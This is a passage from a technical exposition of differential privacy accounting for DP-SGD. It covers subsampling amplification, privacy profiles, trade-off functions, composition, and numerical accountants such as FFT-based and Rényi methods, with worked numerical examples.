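Start with Q on the left. Researchers call this the remove direction, since moving from the left dataset to the right one removes the record. For a threshold κ′ ≥ 1,

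Q − κ′P = q · N(1, σ²) − (κ′ − 1 + q) · N(0, σ²).

Taking out the factor q leaves N(1, σ²) − κN(0, σ²), with κ = 1 + (κ′ − 1)/q. The positive part of that expression integrates to the plain Gaussian divergence at κ. With κ = e^ε, this gives

H_κ′(Q‖P) = q · δ_G(ε) at κ′ = 1 + q(e^ε − 1).

Each point of the plain profile thus becomes one point of the subsampled profile. For example, the plain mechanism has δ ≈ 0.127 at ε = 1. The new threshold is κ′ = 1 + 0.01 × 1.718 = 1.0172, so the new ε is ln 1.0172 ≈ 0.0170, and the new δ is 0.01 × 0.127 = 0.00127.

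Inverting the rule gives δ at a chosen ε for the subsampled mechanism. With q = 0.01 and a final ε of 1, κ′ = 2.718, so κ = 1 + 1.718/0.01 = 172.8 and the ε without subsampling is 5.15. At that ε, δ_G is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, and multiplying by q gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁹.

Now put P on the left, the add direction. The same subtraction gives

P − κQ = (1 − κ(1 − q)) · N(0, σ²) − κq · N(1, σ²).

If κ ≥ 1/(1 − q), the first coefficient is zero or negative. The whole expression is then negative at every y, and the divergence is zero. For smaller κ ≥ 1, taking out the first coefficient leaves a plain Gaussian divergence with the hypotheses swapped, which has the same value by symmetry:

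H_κ(P‖Q) = (1 − κ(1 − q)) · δ_G(log[κq / (1 − κ(1 − q))]).

At ε = 0.005, κ is 1.00501, the first coefficient is 0.00504, and the logarithm is 0.691. Since δ_G(0.691) ≈ 0.191, the divergence is about 0.00096.

| ε | δ, plain Gaussian | δ with sampling, remove direction | δ with sampling, add direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| 0.005 | 0.381 | 0.0026 | 0.00096 |
| 0.017 | 0.378 | 0.0013 | 0 |
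| 0.1 | 0.352 | 0.000073 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |

The two directions have the same δ at ε = 0, where it equals the adversarial advantage, but the two values diverge quickly as ε increases. In the add direction, δ reaches zero at ε = log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01005.

The difference arises because the likelihood ratio Q(y)/P(y) stays above 1 − q, which it approaches as y falls. No output can therefore multiply the odds that the record is absent by more than 1/(1 − q), which is 1.0101 in the example. The ratio has this lower bound because a record in the dataset misses the batch with probability 1 − q, and the output then has the same distribution as if the record were absent. Evidence of presence can be arbitrarily strong, since a very large y is much more likely with the record in the batch than without it and the ratio grows without limit as y increases, although such outputs are extremely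 rare.

The cap also appears in f_q, because the slope of a trade-off function at any point is minus the likelihood ratio at the corresponding threshold. As α approaches 1, the slope of the plain Gaussian curve approaches zero, while the slope of f_q never rises above −0.99.

Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, prove both conversions for arbitrary mechanisms and for every κ above zero, including the thresholds below 1 that matter when outputs combine. For κ ≤ 1 − q the remove direction gives exactly 1 − κ, since Q is then at least κP everywhere. They wanted a general result because earlier methods for converting a stored description of a mechanism's privacy loss into one for its Poisson-sampled version supported only mechanisms that add noise, such as the Gaussian mechanism. They also found that converting the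 profile was numerically more stable than converting the distribution of the privacy loss.

### Amplification by subsampling

The general result behind these formulas is older than the exact curves. If a mechanism is (ε, δ)-private and runs on a Poisson batch instead of the whole dataset, the combination is (ε′, δ′)-private with

ε′ = log(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ.

This is amplification by subsampling. When ε is small, ε′ is close to qε. When ε is large, sampling subtracts at most log(1/q) from ε, so at q = 0.01 an ε of 8 becomes 3.43. The bound on the odds falls from a factor of 2,981 to a factor of 31, but ε itself falls by far less than a factor of 100.

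Subsampling shrinks δ because the hockey-stick divergence is jointly convex, so the divergence between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their components. Q and P are such mixtures. With weight 1 − q, both components are N(0, σ²) and their divergence is zero. With weight q, the components are N(1, σ²) and N(0, σ²), and their divergence is δ_G(ε). The divergence between Q and P is therefore at most qδ_G(ε). Balle and colleagues point out that this argument improves δ but leaves ε unchanged. At ε = 1 it gives a δ of 0.00127, whereas the exact value is 2.7 × 10⁻⁹.

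To capture the improvement in ε they proved a stronger property, which they call advanced joint convexity. Suppose two distributions share a component R:

A = (1 − q)R + qA₁ and B = (1 − q)R + qB₁.

For κ ≥ 1, set κ′ = 1 + q(κ − 1) and w = κ′/κ. Then

H_κ′(A‖B) = q · H_κ(A₁ ‖ (1 − w)R + wB₁).

The proof subtracts κ′B from A. The shared component has weight 1 − q in A and κ′(1 − q) in κ′B, so most of it cancels. The remainder is negative, so we combine it with B₁ on the right-hand side. Plain convexity discards this remainder. Keeping it raises the threshold from κ′ to κ, so an output counts towards δ only if it is much stronger evidence about the unsampled mechanism.

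For a general mechanism, R is the output distribution when the target record is not in the batch, and A₁ is the output distribution when it is. Both are mixtures over the possible draws of the other records. Poisson sampling draws those records independently of the target, so each batch in A₁ can be paired with the batch in R that differs only by lacking the target. The two batches are add/remove neighbours, so the original (ε, δ) guarantee applies to each pair. By joint convexity, it also applies to A₁ and R.

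The identity also shows that the add direction never has a larger δ than the remove direction at the same ε ≥ 0. For the remove direction, R and B₁ are both N(0, σ²), and the identity gives exactly qδ_G(ε). For the add direction, A₁ and R are both N(0, σ²) and B₁ is N(1, σ²), so convexity bounds the divergence by w · q · δ_G(ε), which is at most qδ_G(ε) because w ≤ 1. The remove column of the table is therefore the privacy profile of the step.

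Balle and colleagues show that the general rule is the best possible without more information about the mechanism. A mechanism that checks whether one particular record is in its input and reports the answer by randomised response attains the bound exactly when it runs on a random subsample.

### Why the draw has to stay secret

Amplification depends on the adversary's uncertainty about the batch. Suppose the adversary learns, for each step, whether the random draw would select the target record if the dataset contained it. If the draw would not select the record, the output doesn't help the adversary detect it. If the draw would select it, the adversary faces the Gaussian problem without subsampling. The divergence is then the weighted average of zero and δ_G(ε), so δ = qδ_G(ε) with no reduction in ε. Joint convexity alone gives this weaker bound, which is exact here. Knowing the draw raises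 δ at ε = 1 from 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.00127, a factor of more than 400,000.

Revealing the draw also changes the error rates. An adversary who knows the draw can answer "present" only when it selects the target and y exceeds 0.5. This test has a false positive rate of 0.01 × 30.9%, or 0.31%, and a true positive rate of 0.01 × 69.1%, or 0.69%. Without knowledge of the draw, the best test with the same false positive rate has a true positive rate of only 0.35%. Keeping the draw secret protects mainly against an adversary who wants few false positives. The largest gap between the true and false positive rates is 0.0038 in both cases, so comparing adversarial advantage after one step would miss the damage from revealing the draw.

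Publishing the batch is worse. If a log lists the records in each batch, finding the target's name there proves that the target is in the dataset. The target is sampled with probability q = 0.01, so δ is at least 0.01 at every ε, however much noise the developer adds. Dong and colleagues therefore note that their theorem covers a mechanism that doesn't release the sampled indices.

Even the size of a batch can reveal whether the target record was sampled. The adversary in the standard analysis already knows which of the other records entered, so a batch with one record more than that count must contain the target. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) treats this as a practical concern, because a server that receives contributions from many phones can count the messages in each batch. Adding noise to the published counts and accounting for their privacy loss as a separate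 release doesn't repair the analysis. The counts and the gradient sums depend on the same random draw, and the privacy amplification for the sums relies on that draw staying secret.

Feldman and colleagues instead add a random number of zero vectors to every batch as dummy records. They treat the masked count and the noisy sum as the joint output of one mechanism, find a dominating pair for it, and then apply the mixture rule for sampling. In their experiments with a well-tuned distribution of dummies, masking increased the privacy loss by less than 1% once the expected number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. For a dataset of a million records and q = 0.01, that is about 100 dummies in a batch of 10,000.

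### One symmetric curve

An f-DP guarantee must hold in both orders, but f_q covers only the order in which the null hypothesis is that the record is absent. Dong and colleagues turn f_q into a valid guarantee with the operator C_q (C_p in their notation, where p is the sampling rate). Given a symmetric trade-off function f for the unsampled mechanism, the operator first mixes f with the diagonal to get f_q(α) = q · f(α) + (1 − q)(1 − α). It then symmetrises f_q, as in the clinic example, by taking the minimum of f_q and its reflection f_q⁻¹ and then the largest convex function below that minimum.

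The outcome has a simple form. Let x\* be the point where f(x\*) = x\*, the error rate of the test with equal errors. Then

- C_q(f)(α) = f_q(α) for α from 0 to x\*;
- C_q(f)(α) = x\* + f_q(x\*) − α for α from x\* to f_q(x\*);
- C_q(f)(α) = f_q⁻¹(α) for α from f_q(x\*) to 1.

For f = G₁ and q = 0.01, x\* is 0.309 and f_q(x\*) is 0.688. The curve follows f_q up to α = 0.309, then the line 0.9962 − α up to α = 0.688, and then the reflection of f_q. This line is the supporting line for ε = 0, and 0.9962 is one minus the adversarial advantage of 0.0038.

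Dong and colleagues use the privacy profile to prove that the sampled mechanism is C_q(f)-DP. They convert f into its full set of (ε, δ) pairs, apply the amplification rule to every pair, and eliminate ε from the two formulas. The resulting pairs are exactly the supporting lines of f_q with slope −1 or steeper. Since f is symmetric, its slope at x\* is −1. The diagonal also has slope −1, so mixing it with f leaves the slope at x\* unchanged. The pairs therefore recover f_q only up to x\*. Because the guarantee covers neighbours in both orders, the reflected lines also hold and give the right-hand part, and the line of slope −1 joins the two parts.

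The original theorem is for batches of fixed size, but its proof depends on the sampling scheme only through the amplification rule, so the proof also works for Poisson batches.

Even when a mechanism's guarantee is stated as a single (ε, δ) pair, it matters that the amplification rule is applied to every pair that follows from it. Dong and colleagues plot the case ε = 3, δ = 0.1 and q = 0.2. Amplifying that pair gives ε′ = 1.57 and δ′ = 0.02, which alone would allow a test whose two error rates add up to 0.34. But a mechanism with the original pair also satisfies weaker pairs, including ε = 0 with δ = 0.915, and amplifying that one gives ε′ = 0 and δ′ = 0.183, so the error rates must add up to at least 0.82. No single (ε′, δ′) pair can express both limits.

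For one step of DP-SGD, the symmetric curve C_q(G₁) is only slightly looser than f_q. At a false positive rate of 90%, the lowest false negative rate is 9.91% under f_q and 9.71% under C_q(G₁). The loss becomes a concern when an analyst symmetrises at every step of a long run.

### No Gaussian curve fits one step

It would be convenient if sampling simply turned G_{1/σ} into G_μ with a smaller μ. It doesn't, as Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* with the case q = 1/2 and σ = 1. If the two curves were equal, then for every threshold t

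½Φ(t) + ½Φ(t − 1) = Φ(t − μ).

Differentiating both sides and dividing by the standard normal density leaves

½ + ½ exp(t − ½) = exp(μt − μ²/2).

As t becomes very negative, the left side tends to ½ and the right side to zero, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any q strictly between 0 and 1, with 1 − q in place of the first ½. The contradiction arises because subsampling caps the evidence of absence, while a Gaussian trade-off curve has no such cap.

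The mismatch is large in the running example. Matching the adversarial advantage requires μ ≈ 0.0096, while matching the true positive rate requires μ ≈ 0.030 at 1% false positives and μ ≈ 0.070 at 0.01%. Modi and colleagues raise the issue because many privacy audits measure one pair of error rates and extrapolate the rest of the curve as if it were Gaussian. An auditor who did this for a single sampled step would get a different estimate of μ at each threshold.

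μ also does not work as a safe summary of a single step. For any μ below 1/σ, the true positive rate under Q exceeds what G_μ allows at a high enough threshold, because the bump centred at 1 has a heavier upper tail than a bump centred at μσ, even after multiplication by q. The smallest valid μ for one step is therefore 1/σ, the same as without sampling. In terms of μ-GDP, a batch containing 1% of the data gives one step no amplification, although the table above shows δ falling by a factor of tens of millions at ε = 1.

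### Replace-one neighbours

Under replace-one adjacency, the worst case is a pair of records with opposite full-length gradients, and both output distributions are mixtures:

- (1 − q)N(0, σ²) + qN(−1, σ²) for the first record;
- (1 − q)N(0, σ²) + qN(1, σ²) for the second.

*Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) derives this pair from a more general theorem, as the case of one removal and one insertion. When each dataset has several records that the other lacks, the two distributions are mixtures of Gaussians centred at whole numbers. Each weight is the binomial probability that the batch contains a given number of the differing records.

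Amplifying a replace-one guarantee for the unsampled mechanism is a less direct way to reach this result. Balle and colleagues explain that, under Poisson sampling, a batch containing the differing record has one more element than the same batch without it. The two batches are therefore not replace-one neighbours, so a replace-one guarantee doesn't directly bound the divergence between them. Balle and colleagues do obtain a general bound, but it is cumbersome. The Gaussian mechanism avoids this difficulty because its two mixtures are explicit.

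With σ = 1, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − q + q · exp(y − ½)) / (1 − q + q · exp(−y − ½)).

The numerator rises with y and the denominator falls, so the best test is still a threshold t on y. Its error rates are

- α = (1 − q)Φ(−t) + qΦ(−t − 1);
- β = (1 − q)Φ(t) + qΦ(t − 1).

Here α itself depends on q, so no formula is as short as the one for f_q, but varying t traces the curve. The curve is symmetric because swapping the records only flips the sign of y. The privacy loss is also no longer capped, because a very negative y is strong evidence for the first record, just as a very positive y is for the second.

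Using replace-one instead of add/remove weakens the guarantee more in some parts of the curve than in others. The largest gap between true and false positive rates, reached at t = 0, is q(Φ(1) − Φ(−1)) = 0.0068, which is 1.8 times the add/remove value. At ε = 0.017, δ rises from 0.0013 to 0.0021. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate rises only from 1.08% to 1.09%, and at ε = 1, δ is only about 8% higher. In these last two cases, the record with the opposite gradient almost never produces outputs extreme enough to matter, so the adversary is in effect comparing the second record with pure noise, as under add/remove.

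## Composing the steps of a training run

An adversary learns almost nothing from one step of DP-SGD at q = 0.01 and σ = 1, but a training run has thousands of steps, and the adversary sees the output of every one. The target record is in the dataset for either the whole run or none of it, so the adversary can combine evidence from all T outputs to infer which.

### The product of trade-off functions

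Suppose f is the trade-off function for telling A₀ from A₁, and g is the one for telling B₀ from B₁. An adversary who sees an independent draw from each pair, both under the same hypothesis, must tell A₀ × B₀ from A₁ × B₁. Dong and colleagues define the product f ⊗ g as the trade-off function of this joint problem, and show that it depends on the distributions only through f and g. The order of the factors doesn't matter, and multiplying by the diagonal 1 − α leaves a trade-off function unchanged.

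The f-DP composition theorem covers mechanisms that run one after another, each with access to the earlier outputs. If the i-th mechanism is fᵢ-DP for every possible value of those earlier outputs, then releasing all T outputs is f₁ ⊗ … ⊗ f_T-DP.

DP-SGD needs the adaptive version of the composition theorem because the weights at step 2, and therefore the target example's gradient at that step, depend on the noisy update from step 1. Clipping caps that gradient at length C whatever the weights are, so the one-step bound holds for every history and the theorem applies. The resulting bound is the same as for non-adaptive steps. It is also tight, because the target's gradient could have length C and the same direction at every step, and the T outputs would then be independent.

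Zhu and colleagues prove the same result for dominating pairs. If a pair dominates one step, T independent copies of it dominate T steps. In the analysis of a whole run, the adversary therefore sees T numbers, all drawn from P if the record is absent and all from Q if it is present.

The developer must fix q, σ and T in advance. Ganev and colleagues distinguish this setting from fully adaptive composition, in which the developer chooses the noise or the number of steps in response to earlier outputs, within a fixed budget. Calculations based on the product are not generally valid in the fully adaptive setting, although the simpler rules for Gaussian and Rényi guarantees still hold. A developer who stops early can always report the guarantee for the planned T, because the outputs of the shorter run are a function of the outputs of the full run.

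Gaussian curves have an especially simple product. Take two mechanisms with curves G_μ₁ and G_μ₂. The adversary sees a point in the plane with standard normal noise, centred at (0, 0) if the record is absent and at (μ₁, μ₂) if it is present. Only the position along the line joining the two centres matters, and the centres are √(μ₁² + μ₂²) apart. Hence

G_μ₁ ⊗ … ⊗ G_μ_T = G_μ, with μ = √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²).

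Ten thousand uses of an unsampled Gaussian mechanism with σ = 100 have μ = 0.01 each and μ = 1 together.

The rule helps little with random batches, because the smallest valid μ for a sampled step is 1/σ, the same as without sampling. For 10,000 steps at σ = 1, the rule gives μ = 100, which is effectively no protection, while the true curve at q = 0.01 is close to that of μ = 1.3. Modi and colleagues point out that the rule can also stop being exact when the developer keeps intermediate outputs secret. In their example, a hidden first output determines whether the second output uses the record, with probability ½, which reproduces a sampled step with q = ½.

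### Why (ε, δ) pairs do not compose exactly

An (ε₁, δ₁) guarantee and an (ε₂, δ₂) guarantee always combine to give (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂), but these summed parameters describe the combination poorly.

Randomised response that reports the true bit with probability p = 0.731 satisfies ε = 1 with δ = 0, and that pair gives its exact trade-off function. If it runs twice on the same bit, which records whether a record is present, two reports of "present" occur with probability 53.4% if the record is present and 7.2% if it is absent, a ratio of e². Two reports of "absent" have the inverse ratio, and conflicting reports are equally likely in both cases. The combined trade-off function therefore has three sloping segments, with slopes −e², −1 and −e⁻². No single (ε, δ) pair can match it, because the curve of a pair has only two. Adding the two guarantees gives ε = 2 and δ = 0, which would allow a test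 with both error rates at 11.9%, but the best real test with equal error rates has both at 26.9%.

The gap persists over more steps. Dong and colleagues composed ten mechanisms, each with ε = 0.316 and δ = 0. At δ = 0.001, the smallest valid ε for the combination is 2.89, only slightly below the sum of 3.16, and the trade-off curve from that pair lies far below the true one. Murtagh and Vadhan proved that finding the exact smallest ε for a combination of different (ε, δ) pairs is #P-hard, so the problem is believed to have no efficient exact algorithm, though approximating the answer to any desired accuracy is feasible.

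### Adding privacy losses

The privacy loss of an output y is L(y) = log(Q(y)/P(y)). The likelihood ratio of T independent outputs is the product of their ratios, so the loss of the whole run is the sum of the per-step losses. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test depends only on that sum.

Let Y be the total loss when the record is present and X the total loss when it is absent. Each is a sum of T independent terms, so its distribution is the convolution of the distributions of those terms. With two steps, the probability that the total equals s is the sum, over all r, of the probability that step 1 contributes r and step 2 contributes s − r.

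The profile follows from the distribution of Y alone. The hockey-stick divergence integrates the positive part of Q − e^ε P, and at an output with loss L this equals Q(1 − e^(ε−L)). Hence, for the remove direction,

δ(ε) = E[(1 − e^(ε−Y))₊] = Pr[Y > ε] − e^ε Pr[X > ε].

For a plain Gaussian mechanism, the privacy loss Y is normal with mean μ²/2 and variance μ². After T steps, the mean is Tμ²/2 and the variance is Tμ². A single Gaussian mechanism with parameter √T · μ has the same mean and variance, which recovers the root-sum-of-squares rule. The privacy loss of a sampled step has a skewed distribution whose T-fold convolution has no simple formula, so the analyst has to approximate it.

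### The moments accountant and Rényi accounting

Abadi and colleagues avoided the convolution by tracking moments. For independent losses, E[e^(λY)] over the run is the product of the per-step values, so the logarithms of those values add. Their moments accountant computes the logarithm for one step at many values of λ, multiplies each by T and uses the λ that gives the best (ε, δ) pair. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) credits this method with making DP-SGD usable with reasonable guarantees on common datasets such as MNIST.

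Accountants based on Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov introduced in 2017, later replaced it in many settings. They track essentially the same quantity under another name, since log E[e^(λY)] is λ times the Rényi divergence of order λ + 1. If the divergences of order t add up to R over the run, Mironov's conversion gives

ε = R + log(1/δ) / (t − 1),

and the analyst chooses the order t that makes ε smallest.

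The conversion loses precision in two places. It replaces δ with the larger probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε, then bounds that probability by applying Markov's inequality to a single moment. For the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact ε is 4.38. Using this probability instead of δ raises ε to 4.76, and Markov's inequality raises it further to 5.30, though later conversions are tighter.

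### A numerical accountant, step by step

Numerical accountants approximate the privacy loss distribution itself. Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela built the first one to use the fast Fourier transform (FFT), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*.

1. Choose a dominating pair for one step. In the remove direction this is Q against P. The add direction needs a separate run of the whole procedure, with P against Q.
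2. Lay an evenly spaced grid over the possible losses, from −L to L. Sums of grid points then fall on grid points again.
3. Replace the smooth loss distribution with one that has all its probability on the grid and reveals at least as much.
4. Convolve the grid distribution with itself to get the distribution for T steps.
5. Read off δ(ε) from the formula above.

The third item determines whether the answer is a valid bound. *Connect the Dots* (2022) gives the method that Google's accounting library uses. The accountant computes the exact one-step δ at every grid value of ε and joins the points with straight lines on the e^ε scale. The exact profile is convex on that scale, so the joined curve never falls below it. The joined curve is the exact profile of a pair of discrete distributions. The probability of each grid point under H0 is the change in slope there, and multiplying by e^ε gives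 its probability under H1. Any δ left at the top of the grid becomes the probability of an infinite loss. The paper proves that no other valid pair on the same grid gives a tighter bound.

A very coarse grid, with only whole-number losses from −3 to 3, shows the arithmetic for the plain Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1. The exact answer after two steps is known for this mechanism.

| Loss | −∞ | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ∞ |
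|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if present | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.021 | 0.126 | 0.319 | 0.343 | 0.156 | 0.031 | 0.0015 |
| Probability if absent | 0.0015 | 0.031 | 0.156 | 0.343 | 0.319 | 0.126 | 0.021 | 0.0015 | 0 |

Convolving the "present" row with itself gives a total loss of 2 with probability 0.225, of 3 with probability 0.127, and so on. The formula for δ then gives 0.309 at ε = 1, against an exact value of 0.286. Rounding every loss up to the next grid point is also valid but gives 0.50. Privacy accountants used in practice have much finer grids, since small rounding errors add up over thousands of steps. *Connect the Dots* reports that its method can use a much wider grid spacing than earlier methods and reach the same accuracy.

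Direct convolution over thousands of steps would be slow. The Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, so the accountant transforms the list of probabilities once, raises each entry to the power T and transforms back. With n grid points, each transform takes time proportional to n log n. If σ or q changes during training on a schedule fixed in advance, the accountant transforms one list for each setting, raises its entries to the power of the number of steps that used that setting, and multiplies the results, as *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) describes.

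The FFT treats the grid as periodic, so a total loss just above L reappears near −L, where it no longer counts towards δ. If this error is ignored, the computed δ can be too small. Koskela and co-workers bounded this wrap-around error and the error from cutting off the tails, and *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* extended the analysis to runs whose steps differ.

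Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz made the approach much faster in 2021. Their accountant takes the cumulative distributions of the per-step losses and returns an estimate of the whole privacy profile. According to *Edgeworth Accountant* (2022), this accountant's running time for DP-SGD grows with the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors.

Zhu and colleagues store the characteristic function E[e^(iuY)] of each loss as a formula, multiply these functions across steps and integrate numerically only when a value of δ is needed. An analyst therefore doesn't have to choose a grid before knowing which mechanisms will follow. *Edgeworth Accountant* says the method is not efficient for subsampled mechanisms, which DP-SGD needs. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes another family, saddle-point accountants, which reweight the loss distribution towards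 its tail before applying a normal approximation.

### Reading off the trade-off function

The grid distributions of X and Y also give the trade-off function. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, compute f(α) directly from them:

1. Find the smallest grid value τ for which Pr[X > τ] ≤ α.
2. Set γ = (α − Pr[X > τ]) / Pr[X = τ].
3. Return f(α) = Pr[Y ≤ τ] − γ · Pr[Y = τ].

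The underlying test answers "present" if the total loss exceeds τ, and with probability γ if the loss equals τ. Ties have probability zero for continuous losses but not on a grid, so the random choice is necessary. In the two-step example, if the record is absent, the total loss exceeds 1 with probability 3.8% and equals 1 with probability 9.6%. A test with a false positive rate of exactly 5% must therefore use τ = 1 and answer "present" on 12.8% of ties. If the record is present, the loss is at most 1 with probability 0.588 and equals 1 with probability 0.260, so the false negative rate is 0.588 − 0.128 × 0.260 = 0.555. The exact value is 0.591, so the coarse grid is again conservative.

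As γ goes from 0 to 1, both error rates change linearly, so the computed curve consists of straight segments. The bound is valid because these segments are the exact trade-off curve of a discrete pair that dominates the mechanism. Joining a few exact points of a smooth trade-off function with straight segments would overstate privacy, because a convex curve lies below its chords.

Kulynych and colleagues report that their method takes about 500 milliseconds for 10,000 steps of DP-SGD, with a grid spacing of 10⁻⁴, on an ordinary six-core desktop. The older method calls a separate accountant for many (ε, δ) pairs and takes the envelope of their supporting lines. With the accountant of Gopi and co-workers, the older method took about one minute for 100 pairs and six minutes for 1,000. The difference matters when a developer searches for a suitable σ, because each trial value needs a new evaluation.

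### Compose first, symmetrise last

Applying the operator C_q at each step and composing the resulting symmetric curves gives a valid but unnecessarily loose bound. In *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2020) instead compose f_q with itself T times to get a curve g, and only then take the largest convex function below both g and its reflection g⁻¹.

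The looseness comes from treating each step as if the adversary could face whichever order is more revealing, when in a real run the order is the same at every step. The symmetrised curve of a sampled step allows strong evidence of absence as well as of presence, so composing these curves accumulates evidence of absence that no output could provide.

van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, put the cost at no more than a factor of √2 in μ. The reason is easiest to see for long runs with small q, where the composed curve is close to a Gaussian one and μ is about √T times the standard deviation of the one-step loss. Symmetrising keeps the losses that favour presence and replaces the others with a mirror image of them, which can at most double the variance. With large σ the loss is almost symmetric already, and there is hardly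 any slack. With small σ nearly all the variance comes from evidence of presence, and the factor approaches √2.

At q = 0.01 and σ = 1, symmetrising at every step instead of only at the end raises the standard deviation from about 0.0131 to 0.0171, a factor of 1.3. After 10,000 steps, μ is roughly 1.71 instead of 1.31. For the same training run, the bound on the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% therefore rises from 15% to 27%.

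The final symmetrisation is easy with discrete losses, because the supporting line of slope −1 touches g where the loss changes sign, at α = Pr[X > 0] and β = Pr[Y ≤ 0]. If the remove direction has the larger δ at every ε ≥ 0, the final curve follows g up to that point, then the line, then the reflection of g.

### Pitfalls in accounting for sampled steps

That condition always holds after one step, but Lebeda and colleagues show that it can fail after two. Some accountants were built on the assumption that the worst case for one step remains the worst case for the run. The counterexample is a mechanism that reports whether a batch contains a 1 and is correct with probability ¾. With Poisson sampling at q = ½, it reports "no" with probability ½ if the record is in the dataset and ¾ if it is not.

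| | δ at ε = 0.29 (κ = 4/3) | δ at ε = 0.69 (κ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One step, remove direction | 0.167 | 0 |
| One step, add direction | 0.083 | 0 |
| Two steps, remove direction | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| Two steps, add direction | 0.229 | 0.063 |

After two steps, the add direction gives the larger δ at the smaller ε, and the remove direction gives the larger δ at the larger ε. At the smaller ε, an accountant that tracked only the remove direction would give δ = 0.167 instead of the true 0.229. Lebeda and colleagues found that the worse direction also changes with ε for Laplace noise, a common alternative to Gaussian noise.

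Keeping the two directions separate until the end, as Google's library does, avoids this problem. Lebeda and colleagues searched a wide range of parameters for a similar crossing with Gaussian noise and found none. They conjecture that the remove direction is always the worse one for DP-SGD, but computing both directions takes little work and does not depend on the conjecture.

The labels for the two directions can also cause mistakes. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) identifies an apparent typo in earlier work that put the mixture on the wrong side in the add direction.

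Replace-one neighbours are harder to compose. With Poisson batches and Gaussian noise, Lebeda and colleagues prove that the two opposite records form a dominating pair, so the usual T-fold convolution is valid. With batches of fixed size, the worst records may change roles between steps, because a record's gradient can oppose the rest of the batch at one step and agree with it at the next. Over T steps this gives T + 1 combinations of the two directions. In a two-step example with Laplace noise, each of the three combinations is the worst over some range of ε, so taking the larger of the two pure directions would understate δ. For Gaussian noise, taking the larger divergence of the two directions at every step before composing gives a valid bound. This is again early symmetrisation, and the resulting accountant did not generally outperform a Rényi one.

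An accountant also has to model the batches that the training code draws. The loss-distribution accountant in Opacus, a library for private training in PyTorch, assumes Poisson batches. Lebeda and colleagues give settings where ε is about 1 with Poisson batches but more than 10 with fixed-size batches.

A Rényi accountant gives a larger ε than a loss-distribution accountant for the same training run, so a new method can appear more private than an old one only because its ε was computed with a tighter accountant. Lebeda and colleagues recommend recomputing both ε values with the same accountant, which is possible only if the older paper reported its accounting parameters, such as q, σ, T, δ and the sampling scheme.

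## How sampling rate, noise multiplier and number of steps set the curve

An accountant can compute the curve for any q, σ and T, but its output does not show how the curve would move if the developer doubled the batch or halved the noise. For long runs with a small sampling rate, a short formula does. The run's trade-off function approaches a Gaussian one, G_μ, with

μ ≈ q · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

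Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved this limit for Poisson batches.

### Where the formula comes from

Let r(y) = exp((2y − 1)/(2σ²)) be the likelihood ratio of the Gaussian mechanism without sampling, and let g = r − 1. The privacy loss of one sampled step is then log(1 + qg). Under H0, g averages zero, because a likelihood ratio always averages 1 when the record is absent. Its average square is

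χ² = e^(1/σ²) − 1,

which statisticians call the chi-squared divergence of N(1, σ²) from N(0, σ²).

When qg is small, the loss is approximately qg − q²g²/2. Under H0, qg has mean zero, so the loss has mean about −q²χ²/2 and variance about q²χ². Under H1, each output is 1 + qg times as likely as under H0, which raises the mean loss by about q²χ², to q²χ²/2, and barely changes the variance.

Over T independent steps, the means and variances of the privacy loss add, and by the central limit theorem the total loss is approximately normal. Its mean is −Tq²χ²/2 under H0 and +Tq²χ²/2 under H1, and its variance is Tq²χ² under both. A plain Gaussian mechanism with parameter μ has a normally distributed loss with mean −μ²/2 under H0, mean +μ²/2 under H1, and variance μ² under both. The two match when μ² = Tq²χ², which gives the formula for μ.

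In the formal theorem, T grows while q√T approaches a constant and σ stays fixed. As T grows, each step leaks less, and the sum of the third moments of the losses, which measures how lopsided they are, shrinks to zero. Bu and colleagues prove the same limit for mechanisms with non-Gaussian noise, replacing e^(1/σ²) − 1 with the mechanism's own chi-squared divergence, provided that no single output makes the record's presence certain and the likelihood ratio has a finite fourth moment. The limit also applies to Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each update using past gradients, because Adam computes its updates from gradients that are already noisy. The final symmetrisation has no effect in the limit because G_μ is already symmetric.

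### What each parameter does

The parameter μ is proportional to q, because a record that enters half as many batches shifts each step's privacy loss half as much. μ also grows with the square root of T, so quadrupling the number of steps only doubles it.

When the noise multiplier σ is large, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², so μ ≈ q√T/σ and doubling σ roughly halves μ. When σ is small, √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) is close to e^(1/(2σ²)), so μ rises exponentially in 1/σ². The table gives the formula's values for q = 0.01 and T = 1,000.

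| σ | 1/σ | √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.32 | 2.3 |

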